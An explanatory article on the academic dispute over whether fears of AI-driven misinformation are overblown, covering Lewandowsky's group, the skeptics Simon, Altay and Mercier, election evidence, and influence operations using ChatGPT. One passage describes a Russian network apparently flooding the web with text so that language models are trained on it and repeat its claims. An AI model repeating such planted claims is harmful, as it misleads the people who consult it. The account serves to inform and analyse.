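# Stephan Lewandowsky and the skeptics who say fears of AI misinformation are overblown

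## Who is arguing, and what they have published

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians, journalists and many AI researchers have warned that AI will fill public life with convincing falsehoods and so damage democracy. In October 2023, three European researchers, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argued that these fears are overblown. The cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky, his long-standing collaborator Ullrich Ecker and five co-authors hold that misinformation in general does real harm, and that colleagues who play it down may lead policymakers to ignore it. The two groups have been answering each other in print since, most directly in the journal *American Psychologist* in 2026.

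Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. *The gateway (mis)belief model* quotes a nearly identical definition from an American Psychological Association consensus report, which describes misinformation as "false or otherwise misleading regardless of source or intent". Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose to deceive. The two sides hardly differ on these definitions. In December 2024, Mercier appeared on an *Undark* magazine podcast with Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge social psychologist and one of Lewandowsky's co-authors. In that episode, *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, the hosts, Borel and Rothschild (2024), found them "pretty much on the same page" about definitions.

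The size of the problem depends heavily on what a researcher counts as misleading. Fake news, meaning invented stories presented as journalism, makes up between 1 and 5 percent of the news people consume, a range both guests cited. Van der Linden also counts material that contains some truth but misleads through missing context or bad logic. He told Borel and Rothschild that misleading health content may fill 20 or 30 percent of people's feeds, and that manipulated political images may be up to a quarter of all the images people see on a platform like Facebook. He offered these estimates in conversation, and they cover only particular kinds of content, so they can't be treated as a competing total to the 1 to 5 percent.

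Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is the kind that produces text and runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Microtargeting means sending people political messages chosen or written to fit their personal traits. Campaigns did this long before ChatGPT, but an LLM could in principle write a different message for every voter at very little cost.

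### The researchers

Lewandowsky holds a chair in cognitive psychology at the University of Bristol, and Ecker works at the University of Western Australia. Both have spent years studying the continued-influence effect in the laboratory. This is the finding that a false claim continues to shape people's reasoning even after a correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual procedure. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, a later one withdraws it, and the experimenters then ask open questions about what happened. Many people still rely on the withdrawn cause, even when they demonstrably remember the correction. That result gives researchers reason to doubt that fact-checks can simply undo the damage.

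Lewandowsky's interests later widened to online platforms. In his University of Bristol profile, *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky*, he describes his subject as the "pressure points" between online technology and human cognition, and what they mean for democracy. He also advises European policymakers. According to the British Academy's *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky FBA*, he was first author of a 2020 report, *Technology and Democracy*, that helped shape EU digital legislation. Ecker worked from 2020 to 2024 on a project to design a "toolkit" against misinformation. The Australian Research Council funded the project and is also listed as the funder of *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), the group's main paper in this exchange.

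Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, came to misinformation through his broader work on human communication. He starts from evolution, arguing that communication could not have evolved if listeners had lost more than they gained from what others told them, so people must be fairly good at judging whom and what to believe. He told Borel and Rothschild that even three-year-olds can do this, and that studies of advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytizing all find very small effects.

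Altay wrote his doctorate under Mercier between 2018 and 2021 and is now an experimental psychologist at the University of Zurich. He studies why some false beliefs are widespread even though people have the mental equipment to resist misinformation, according to *Sacha Altay*, his biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute. Simon, a communication scholar at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, has worked on AI in news and the public sphere since 2019, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Felix M. Simon*.

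One camp formed its views on experiments in which a planted falsehood sticks, and the other on evidence that most attempts to persuade the public fail. Both findings can be true, because a participant in a laboratory reads the whole story and has no particular reason to distrust it, while a voter scrolling through a feed may skip the message or dislike its source. The camps have had some contact. Altay's *Curriculum Vitae*, under the name Yesilaltay, lists a 2022 talk to the Bristol research group under which the university files Lewandowsky's papers.

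### The exchange, from 2023 to 2026

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) opened the exchange with *Misinformation reloaded?*, a peer-reviewed commentary published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the British government hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They argued that generative AI would have modest effects on misinformation at best, despite fears that it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. In the press release *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Simon (2023) said he hoped to bring "some healthy scepticism" to the debate about regulation. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) had already argued more generally, in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, that researchers and journalists overstate how common misinformation is and how much effect it has.

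Lewandowsky's side attacked this general position. In January 2024, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) disputed the view that misinformation is only a symptom of social ills and not a cause. Their paper, *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, called the choice between the two a false dichotomy, a point the two sides were still arguing over in 2026. In February 2024, van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky (2024) wrote for a general audience on the website *The Conversation*, where they addressed the charge that concern about disinformation is a moral panic.

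*Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, the best-known statement, followed on 6 June 2024 as a four-page comment in *Nature*. Ecker and Roozenbeek wrote it with van der Linden, Li Qian Tay, John Cook, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and Lewandowsky. Much of the published summary concerns the researchers themselves. They write that, in a polarized climate, critics have attacked people who combat falsehoods and labelled them "unelected arbiters of truth". They reply that the fight against misinformation is "valid, warranted and urgently required".

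In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* (October 2024), the psychologists Jennifer Allen and David Rand pointed to the effective shutdown of the Stanford Internet Observatory and to attacks on researchers at the University of Washington, and blamed both on conservatives' complaints of censorship. They also explained why the "arbiter" charge is hard to escape. Researchers who study only claims that fact-checkers have already debunked are fairly safe from accusations of bias, but they miss most of what misleads people. To cover far more of the problem, they have to include misleading content that isn't strictly false, which requires contestable judgements. Allen and Rand suggested testing experimentally how a piece of content affects people's beliefs, and counting it as misleading on that basis. Van der Linden's side has more need of such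 a test because he favours the wide definition.

A few pages later, the same issue of *Nature* carried a review with the opposite emphasis, by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), who belong to neither group. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* sets out to correct three common beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of false or inflammatory content online, that algorithms are largely to blame for this, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization.

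Much of their case compares the reach of misinformation with the total amount of content people see. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a figure the press repeated widely, but those posts made up only 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds. Budak and colleagues make the same argument about deepfakes (realistic video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show something that never happened). One count found 31 deepfake videos on YouTube with more than 500,000 views each, a small number relative to the scale of the platform. By comparison, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 drew a combined 776.3 million views, which was only 0.04 percent of the total.

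Budak and colleagues conclude that exposure to misinformation is low and falls mostly on a narrow fringe with strong motives to look for it. Around the 2016 US election, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites. From 2017 to 2021, untrustworthy sites drew between 0.1 and 4.4 percent of web traffic across the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Americans, however, guess that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

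That is solid evidence about fake news, but weaker evidence about misinformation in the broader sense. Most of the underlying studies label whole websites as untrustworthy. This method counts true stories on bad sites as misinformation and misses false stories on good ones, and Budak and colleagues acknowledge both errors. It would also miss a misleading headline in a respectable newspaper. Budak and colleagues want platforms held to account for what the heaviest consumers see, because they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest there. They also warn that harms may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where data are scarce. The review has little to do with generative AI. *Nature* received the manuscript in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed.

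Both articles appeared in the same issue of a journal. Allen and Rand write that the debate "largely hinges on definitions." They say outright fake news is rare, but misinformation is common and has large effects if the term covers whatever leaves people misinformed. This explains the disagreement over how much misinformation there is, but doesn't settle the one over what it causes. Mercier and van der Linden agreed on definitions and still could not agree whether false claims change what people do or just supply reasons for what they already wanted.

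In October 2024 van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky restated their position on a London School of Economics blog. On 12 December, three days after the *Undark* podcast, *American Psychologist* published the full-length version online, by the seven people who wrote the *Nature* comment. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) set out to rebut the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on notable political or behavioural outcomes. The print version appeared in September 2025.

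Between those two dates, the skeptics returned to AI. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a July 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and judged that the predicted upheaval had not come. Their view went against a broad consensus. One survey they cite found that 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Another found that 84 percent of the public in eight countries worried about the use of AI to create fake content.

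Altay and Mercier (2026) responded directly to the *American Psychologist* paper in a commentary, *Misinformation is a symptom*. They agreed with Ecker's group that nobody should ignore misinformation, but traced both the false beliefs and the behaviour to deeper causes such as polarization and mistrust. Ecker's group, this time with Tay as lead author, replied that misinformation is also a cause, in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026).

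Lewandowsky and Altay, though opponents in this debate, wrote an 82-page report for the European Union together with ten other people: Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026), *Fractured reality*, dated 9 April. Its official abstract, under the title *How democracy can win the global struggle over the information space*, blames platforms for amplifying "mis- and disinformation that erode democratic resilience". Co-authors don't necessarily agree with every sentence of a joint report, but Altay put his name to one that treats misinformation as a danger to democracy, which suggests the two camps are closer than their papers' titles make them look.

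### Two layers of the dispute

These publications mix two questions. The first is whether misinformation in general does much harm. The two sides answer each other by name on this question, and it is the only one covered in the published summaries of the 2024 *Nature* comment and the 2026 exchange. The second is whether generative AI makes matters worse, and on that the two sides mostly don't address each other's arguments. Simon, Altay and Mercier list the people whose fears about AI they mean to answer, and the list includes journalists, AI researchers and other commentators, but nobody from Lewandowsky's group. They do cite a 2022 review led by Ecker, but to support their point that partisanship and existing trust decide whether a politician can get away with dismissing real evidence as fake.

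Knowing how much damage misinformation does would not settle whether AI will make it worse. The skeptics' argument about AI depends partly on their general view, because if people see little misinformation and rarely act on it, making more of it should change little. But misinformation could already do serious damage, as Lewandowsky's group argues, and generative AI might still add hardly anything if falsehoods were already easy to make and the main obstacle is getting people to look at them. Someone could also accept everything Altay and Mercier wrote in 2026 about misinformation as a symptom, and still worry that a chatbot able to argue with one voter at a time will persuade people in ways that a fake news site cannot.

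## The skeptics' case: more and better fakes would change little

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier answer the fear of personalized misinformation mainly by citing the weak record of microtargeting. Later experiments with LLMs have tested microtargeting more directly. Their replies to the fears about quantity and quality rest mostly on how audiences behave, so those replies may still hold as models improve.

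### Quantity and quality

Both sides agree that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce. The extra supply would change what people read only if misinformation were scarce now or many people wanted more of it than they could find. The skeptics reject both possibilities. A false post costs almost nothing to write, is rarely behind a paywall, and often goes unread. People who want a story that supports their side can already find one, since they care more about the broad narrative than the details. On this view, heavy consumers of misinformation trust institutions less and are more partisan than other people, but have no better access to it. The skeptics note that conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, even though anyone with an internet connection can find them.

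People's attention is also limited, so a million extra posts would mostly compete with one another and with everything else on the screen. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay cite an experiment that comes close to testing the effect of volume alone. An advertising campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and had minimal impact. But voters know when they are seeing an ad, so the experiment is better evidence about repetition than about deception. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that AI material could matter more on subjects where little other information circulates.

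Some people worry less that a flood of fakes will persuade the public than that it will leave people unsure what to believe. Simon and Altay reply that most people get their news from a few familiar sources, and that an outlet caught using AI to mislead its audience would probably not survive. Surveys support the first point, since people still turn to mainstream media even where they say they don't trust it much.

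On quality, the skeptics point out that Photoshop has let people make convincing false images for decades, yet most people who spread misinformation use simpler methods. They crop a photograph, slow down a video or put a new caption on an old picture, and in 2023 fact-checkers were struggling more with these "cheapfakes" than with deepfakes. Polish can even be a drawback if it makes a clip look staged. The source also matters more than realism. Simon and Altay give the example of a poor-quality phone video that would have far more impact if the BBC shared it than a flawless video from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

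In a footnote, they concede that the incentive to make crude fakes may be weakening. Crude fakes made sense when a good one took days of work, but once a convincing deepfake takes minutes, many propagandists will see little reason to make crude ones. They call it an open empirical question whether the added realism will persuade more people.

### The 20-to-100 calculation

AI can also improve reliable news. The skeptics wrote in 2023 that, because reliable content is so much more common, misinformation's gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than that of reliable content for AI to shift the balance towards misinformation.

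The figure comes from a simulation that Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) published in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* They compared two remedies, reducing acceptance of misinformation and raising trust in reliable news, using a score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. They argued that because misinformation is so rare, even successful efforts against it can barely raise the score.

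The same logic gives the ratio. Suppose people read 100 news items, 5 of them misinformation, and every item counts equally. If misinformation becomes twice as appealing, they read 5 more false items. To cancel those out, they must read 5 more reliable items, an increase of about 5.3 percent over the original 95. A 5.3 percent increase in reliable news therefore offsets a 100 percent increase in misinformation, a ratio of 19 to 1. If 1 item in 100 is misinformation, the ratio is 99 to 1. In general it is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of misinformation. The skeptics' figures of 20 and 100 are these two results, rounded, and they match the 1 to 5 percent range for fake news.

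So the result depends heavily on a narrow definition. If misleading content made up 20 percent of what people read, the ratio would be 4 to 1, and at 30 percent, a little over 2 to 1. Van der Linden's estimates for misleading health content fall in that range. The ratio also differs from person to person, and is 1 to 1 for someone whose reading is half misinformation.

The sum also assumes that harm grows in proportion to volume, and that one false item cancels one true item, whatever they are about. But an accurate football report doesn't help a voter who has just read the wrong election date.

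Another difficulty is that the calculation lets people read more of everything, while the quantity argument depends on attention being finite. Suppose instead that people always read exactly 100 items and choose among them in proportion to their appeal. Doubling the appeal of misinformation then raises its share from 5 to about 9.5 percent, and the appeal of reliable news would also have to double to restore the old balance. Misinformation would have to become 19 times as appealing as it is now, relative to reliable news, before people read equal amounts of both. This is still reassuring for anyone worried that misinformation will overtake reliable news, but much less so for anyone worried that its share will double.

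In 2023 the skeptics knew of no argument that AI would favour misinformation so lopsidedly. By 2025 Simon and Altay had conceded part of the point. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)* they assume that cheaper high-quality content helps misinformation producers proportionally more than it helps publishers. News organizations risk their reputations if an AI system makes mistakes, and savings matter less to them because they already have money and staff. On quantity, Simon and Altay go further and suppose, for the sake of argument, that people use AI only to make misinformation.

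Norwegian newsrooms' experience fits the revised view. In January 2025, TV2, Dagbladet and VG all envisaged chatbots that would answer readers' questions about politics before that year's parliamentary election. They later shelved the idea, according to *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026). At the broadcaster NRK, an AI fact-checking system could not tell which claims were worth checking, and staff could not go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand.

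Simon and Altay still expected AI misinformation to have little effect on elections. Their case now rests on weak demand for misinformation and on trust in familiar sources. It no longer depends on reliable news also benefiting from AI.

### The 2024 elections

The 2024 elections, in which close to half the world's population had a chance to vote, tested the skeptics' case. Simon, McBride and Altay (2024) stated their position before the American vote, in a September article for *MIT Technology Review* called *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*. The following July, *Don't Panic (Yet)* compiled counts by other researchers and organizations.

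| Where | What they counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1 percent |
| Britain | Confirmed viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes | 16 |
| EU and French elections | Viral cases of the same kind | 11 in total |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during the elections | Under 1 percent |
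| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6 percent |
| Bangladesh | Content examined by professional fact-checkers | 1.9 percent (deepfakes only) |

Low counts from so many places make it hard to argue that deepfakes flooded the 2024 elections, but they are weaker evidence about anything else AI might have done. Fact-checkers can often spot a fake video, but text written by an LLM looks like any other text, so the counts probably miss much of it. They also don't measure how many people saw each item or changed their minds. The British and European counts have no total to compare them with.

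One item can also matter more than its share suggests. In New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Calvet-Bademunt recounts the incident while arguing that the wider fears lacked evidence. In Slovakia, a fake recording that suggested electoral fraud by the pro-European candidate went viral two days before the 2023 election, which the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay agree with researchers who attribute the result to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling. That explanation is plausible, but there is no way to test how the election would have gone without the recording.

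These skeptics argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces such as gaps between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections" but leaves room for subtler ones. Polls often miss by a few points anyway, and a smaller shift than that can decide a close election.

In 2023 the skeptics relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and said they could not rule out larger harm elsewhere. The 2025 essay adds India, Bangladesh and South Africa, but still limits its conclusions to broadly democratic countries. Simon and Altay warn against assuming that people in poorer countries are more gullible, but accept that press freedom and other safeguards are often weaker there.

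Counting deceptive fakes may also miss much of what campaigns do with AI. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), researchers interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, and fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both India and Taiwan. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. This supports the skeptics' claim that deception was limited, but it also means that propagandists can use AI heavily even when few deepfakes are counted.

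### Influence campaigns since 2023

There is good evidence that AI increases the supply of misinformation. The clearest comes from DCWeekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. They then used an OpenAI model to rewrite material from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the switch because traces of the model's instructions sometimes appeared in the published text.

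The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier pre-AI period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the website equally credible. The researchers acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site in September 2023, but the leaked instructions make AI the most likely explanation for much of the increase.

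The skeptics can accept all this, since the study measured production and the survey showed the articles to people who might never have found them otherwise. But DCWeekly does complicate the quantity argument. Most of its articles seem to have been there to make the site look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story, which they could do even if hardly anyone read them. One such story, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it.

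AI also changes who can afford to run such an operation. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025), an investigator at the firm Alethea said generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such operations.

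The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, recorded AI use in 147 of the 540 foreign influence incidents it counted for 2025, or 27 percent, up from 41 the year before (EEAS 2026). Russian operations targeted elections in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire. Before the German vote, fake accounts spread AI images of the country overwhelmed by chaos and crime.

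The EEAS describes much of the AI material as low in quality, with little engagement from real users and limited impact, which is close to what the skeptics predicted. It also warns that its sample isn't representative. About 88 percent of the recorded content came from X, partly because data from X are easier to obtain, and some of the rise since 2024 may reflect where analysts looked. But that alone is unlikely to explain a more than threefold increase in one year.

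One tactic in the EEAS report could get around the limits of human attention. Analysts suspect that Portal Kombat, a Russian network, floods the web with text in many languages so that LLMs will be trained on it. The text can do harm even if nobody reads it, provided that chatbots repeat its claims. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and information, so the tactic's reach was limited then. Its reach will grow as more people consult chatbots about politics.

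By October 2026 OpenAI had found campaigns that it considered more serious. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point severity scale. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, writes that these were the company's first reports of what it considers high-impact campaigns.

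The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees wrote much of its published material themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and audio scripts, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. They also used it to help write updates for their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

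The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Using the same tool, they had much more success with established outlets than with comments, which fits the skeptics' argument about sources. But they also used ChatGPT to polish the articles and their pitches to editors, so AI helped them take advantage of the outlets' credibility, which they could not have built for themselves. OpenAI wrote that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Neither case includes a measure of how many readers changed their minds.

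Counts like those from 2024 do not seem to have appeared yet for the American midterms of November 2026. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) covers the run-up, applying AI detectors to candidates' websites, emails and posts on X from 2023 to 2025. It reports growing use of AI and a lack of disclosure, but a campaign email written by an LLM may be accurate. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that 2024 had brought no catastrophe and warned against mistaking that for stability. A low count would also be less reassuring than it was in 2024, because fewer people are looking. Axios reported that the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA have all cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence with private companies.

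### Moral panic and the cost of alarm

If the danger is modest, the skeptics need to explain why so many experts fear it. *Misinformation reloaded?* places the fears in a long line of moral panics about new technologies. A moral panic is a bout of intense public concern over something that seems to threaten society. The skeptics attribute part of the fear to the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that others are easier to fool than they are.

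Simon and Altay later added incentives to their explanation for the alarm. AI companies benefit when their products sound powerful, researchers and journalists get attention for bold predictions, and politicians can look decisive by confronting a new technology. They also accept that many worried people are sincere, especially those who have watched digital tools damage democracy in their own countries. These motives may explain why the alarm spread, but they can't show that it was wrong, because a company may still be right about what its product can do even if it benefits from saying so.

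The skeptics think that alarm can itself do harm. In 2023 they warned that it could lower trust in accurate news and draw attention away from scams and nonconsensual pornography. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay add that hasty laws against AI misinformation could restrict legitimate speech, and that voters who believe AI has corrupted an election may reject a fair result. They would rather people focused on restrictive voter ID laws, purges of the electoral roll and the intimidation of election officials. But the evidence for a loss of trust is thin. They cite an American survey in which people who consumed more news about AI worried more about its role in election misinformation, but people who were already worried may seek out such news.

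Simon and Altay apply their doubts about media effects to their own warning about alarmist stories, which they expect to do little harm compared with the deeper causes of declining trust. They also accept that the warnings before 2024 may have done some good. If those warnings led platforms, officials and journalists to prepare better, the quiet elections are weaker evidence that there was never any danger. Simon and Altay even allow that overreacting to AI may, on average, do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

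## Lewandowsky's case: misinformation does harm, and AI adds to it

Ecker and colleagues dispute the skeptics' general view of misinformation. They argue in *American Psychologist* that the prevalence of misinformation is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied", and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour.

### How common misinformation is

The group had explained earlier why it thinks the usual counts are too low. Counts based on lists of bad websites leave out misleading stories on respectable sites. They also miss false stories that start on an obscure site and reach people through newspapers or friends who would never cite the original, as Tay and colleagues pointed out in January 2024. DCWeekly's false story about Zelensky's yachts spread this way once members of Congress repeated it.

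In the EU report that Lewandowsky jointly led and Altay co-wrote, Scharfbillig and colleagues collect estimates made in several different ways.

| What researchers measured | Share that was misinformation or came from untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|
| Visits to news websites, Britain and Germany, 2017–2021 | Under 1 percent |
| Visits to news websites, United States and France, 2017–2021 | 4 percent |
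| Engagement with news on Facebook, United States and France, 2017–2021 | 19 and 23 percent |
| Political images on Facebook, 2020 US election | About 20 percent, including some satire |
| Social media posts about climate change | 16 to 28 percent |
| Online content about cancer, average of nine studies | 40 percent |

The first three rows come from a 2022 study led by Altay and rely on lists of untrustworthy websites. The American figure rises from 4 to 19 percent because the measure changes from visits to engagement, such as likes and comments, while the definition of misinformation stays the same. People react to far fewer posts than they see, so a small group of keen partisans can raise that figure. The cancer figure describes what is available on one subject, and someone who never looks the subject up may see none of it.

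So average exposure can be low while some people, at some moments, see a lot of misinformation. One study in the EU report found misinformation in all of the top 50 TikTok videos about prostate cancer screening, which matters to a man deciding whether to have the test. The report also cites an American survey in which only a quarter of respondents rejected all five common misconceptions about cancer on a list. But people can also pick up a misconception from a relative or guess wrong, and Scharfbillig and colleagues concede that such beliefs are hard to trace to social media.

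### The vaccine stories on Facebook

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) shows how much depends on the definition of misinformation. Jennifer Allen and David Rand, who wrote the *Scientific American* article on definitions, worked with Duncan Watts, a computational social scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. They studied how far misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook during the first three months of the American COVID-19 vaccine rollout had lowered Americans' willingness to get vaccinated.

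They began with experiments that measured how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed 18,725 people's intention to get the vaccine. They then used machine learning and ratings from ordinary readers to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021. Finally, they combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many people had seen the link, so a story's impact depended on both how persuasive it was and how far it spread.

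Seeing a false headline lowered the intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points, according to Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*. But stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, or 0.3 percent. With about 233 million American users, that is one view for every 27 people. Dividing 1.5 points by 27 gives an average drop of about 0.06 points, close to the 0.05 that the full model produced. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine were less persuasive per view, but so many more people saw them that they lowered intentions by just over 2 points, 46 times as much as the flagged stories did.

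The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Nobody had shown that the vaccine killed him, and the article included that caveat, but the headline implied that it did. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the headline drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined.

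The skeptics can point out that fake news, in the sense they usually mean, had almost no effect overall. The 1.36-point effect that the EU report lists for flagged content must describe people who saw the content, and hardly anyone did. Lewandowsky's group can reply that counting only flagged falsehoods misses about 98 percent of the estimated damage. The study also makes it harder to argue that media content merely confirms what people already think, because the experiments changed the intentions of people who had not chosen what to read.

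It is less clear that the 46-fold figure measures misinformation. Van der Linden led an American Psychological Association panel that defines misinformation broadly enough to include the *Tribune* headline, which is the main example in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). But the unflagged category contains anything that made people warier of the vaccine, and some of those stories were presumably fair reports of rare deaths. Headlines tended to have a larger effect the more strongly they suggested that the vaccine was dangerous, and a true headline can suggest that too.

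The study also measured intentions, which are easier to shift than decisions. It estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had never seen the sceptical content, but described that analysis as exploratory.

The result supports the skeptics' argument about AI more than it supports that of Lewandowsky's group. The most damaging story contained no fabrication, but it ran in an established newspaper and reached a very large audience. AI could write many similar headlines quickly, but it could not put them in front of the *Tribune*'s readers.

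### Symptom or cause

The panel led by van der Linden also graded the evidence on misinformation's effects, and found that they are typically very large for beliefs, modest for attitudes such as trust in institutions, and small for intentions. Few studies measure behaviour directly. Van der Linden and another panel member, Jon Roozenbeek, co-wrote the *American Psychologist* article, so this grading is not the work of skeptics. Van der Linden told Borel and Rothschild that small effects still matter because a few percentage points can decide an election, and a campaign only has to move a vulnerable subgroup.

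In a 2026 commentary, Altay and Mercier question whether false beliefs cause the behaviour that accompanies them. They grant that misinformation shapes the form a false belief takes. A mother who distrusts vaccines says they cause autism because that is the story going around. But they argue that the story need not be why she refuses vaccination. On their account, mistrust or polarization draws her to the story, leads her to believe it and makes her refuse. Belief and refusal would then be correlated in surveys even if neither caused the other.

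In a debate with van der Linden, Mercier explained why he starts with mistrust. He said that vaccination is deeply counterintuitive, because it means injecting a healthy baby with something that began in a sick person, and that some people have rejected it in every society that has introduced it. He thinks the puzzle is why most parents agree to it.

Tay and colleagues replied that mistrust makes people receptive to misinformation, but misinformation can also deepen mistrust. They also want researchers to count the indirect effects of misinformation. Suppose a false story raises vaccine refusal by 1 percentage point directly, and by another 2 through damaged trust in doctors. The total effect is 3 points. A researcher who compares people with equal trust today will find only 1, because the comparison leaves out the effect that came through lost trust. But a researcher who ignores trust will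 probably overestimate the effect, since distrustful people also seek out such stories. This problem had come up when Mercier debated van der Linden. Mercier said that once you control for exposure, only people's prior attitudes matter, and van der Linden asked where those attitudes had come from.

In 2024 Tay and colleagues proposed testing whether misinformation is only a symptom by imagining a world identical to ours except that it contains no misinformation. If misinformation were only a symptom, nothing else in that world would be different, a result they call "clearly implausible". People can invent some false beliefs on their own, such as superstitions, but few parents would have come up with the idea that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. That idea spread because the press heavily covered fraudulent research.

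Altay and Mercier accept that misinformation has some effect, because they agree that without the autism story people would hold different false beliefs. The test works well against someone who denies any effect, but against Altay and Mercier it has to be applied to vaccine refusal itself. Suppose 15 of 100 parents refuse the vaccine. Five would refuse whatever they had heard, and the other ten refuse only because they both distrust doctors and have heard the autism story. Without the story, refusals would fall from 15 to 5, and they would fall just as far if those ten parents trusted their doctors. The story and the mistrust are both causes of the same ten refusals, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent. Altay and Mercier in effect assume that very few real parents are like those ten, because most would have found another reason to refuse.

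Tay and colleagues also compare misinformation to a lit match. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but we usually blame the match because oxygen is always there. In the same way, they argue, existing mistrust doesn't excuse the people who spread vaccine falsehoods. But the analogy can work against them if misleading health content is as common as they say. Misinformation is then the oxygen, and distrust of doctors, which varies from parent to parent, is the match.

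A good experiment would expose parents to the story at random, measure their trust beforehand, and then record whether they vaccinated their children. If Altay and Mercier are right, the exposed parents would mention autism more often but would not refuse vaccines more often. If Tay and colleagues are right, refusals would rise, probably most among the distrustful, and trust might fall afterwards. No ethics committee would allow this experiment. PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* reports that Altay himself has called for research that goes beyond correlations, so both sides have reason to look for natural experiments, in which events happen to expose some people and not others.

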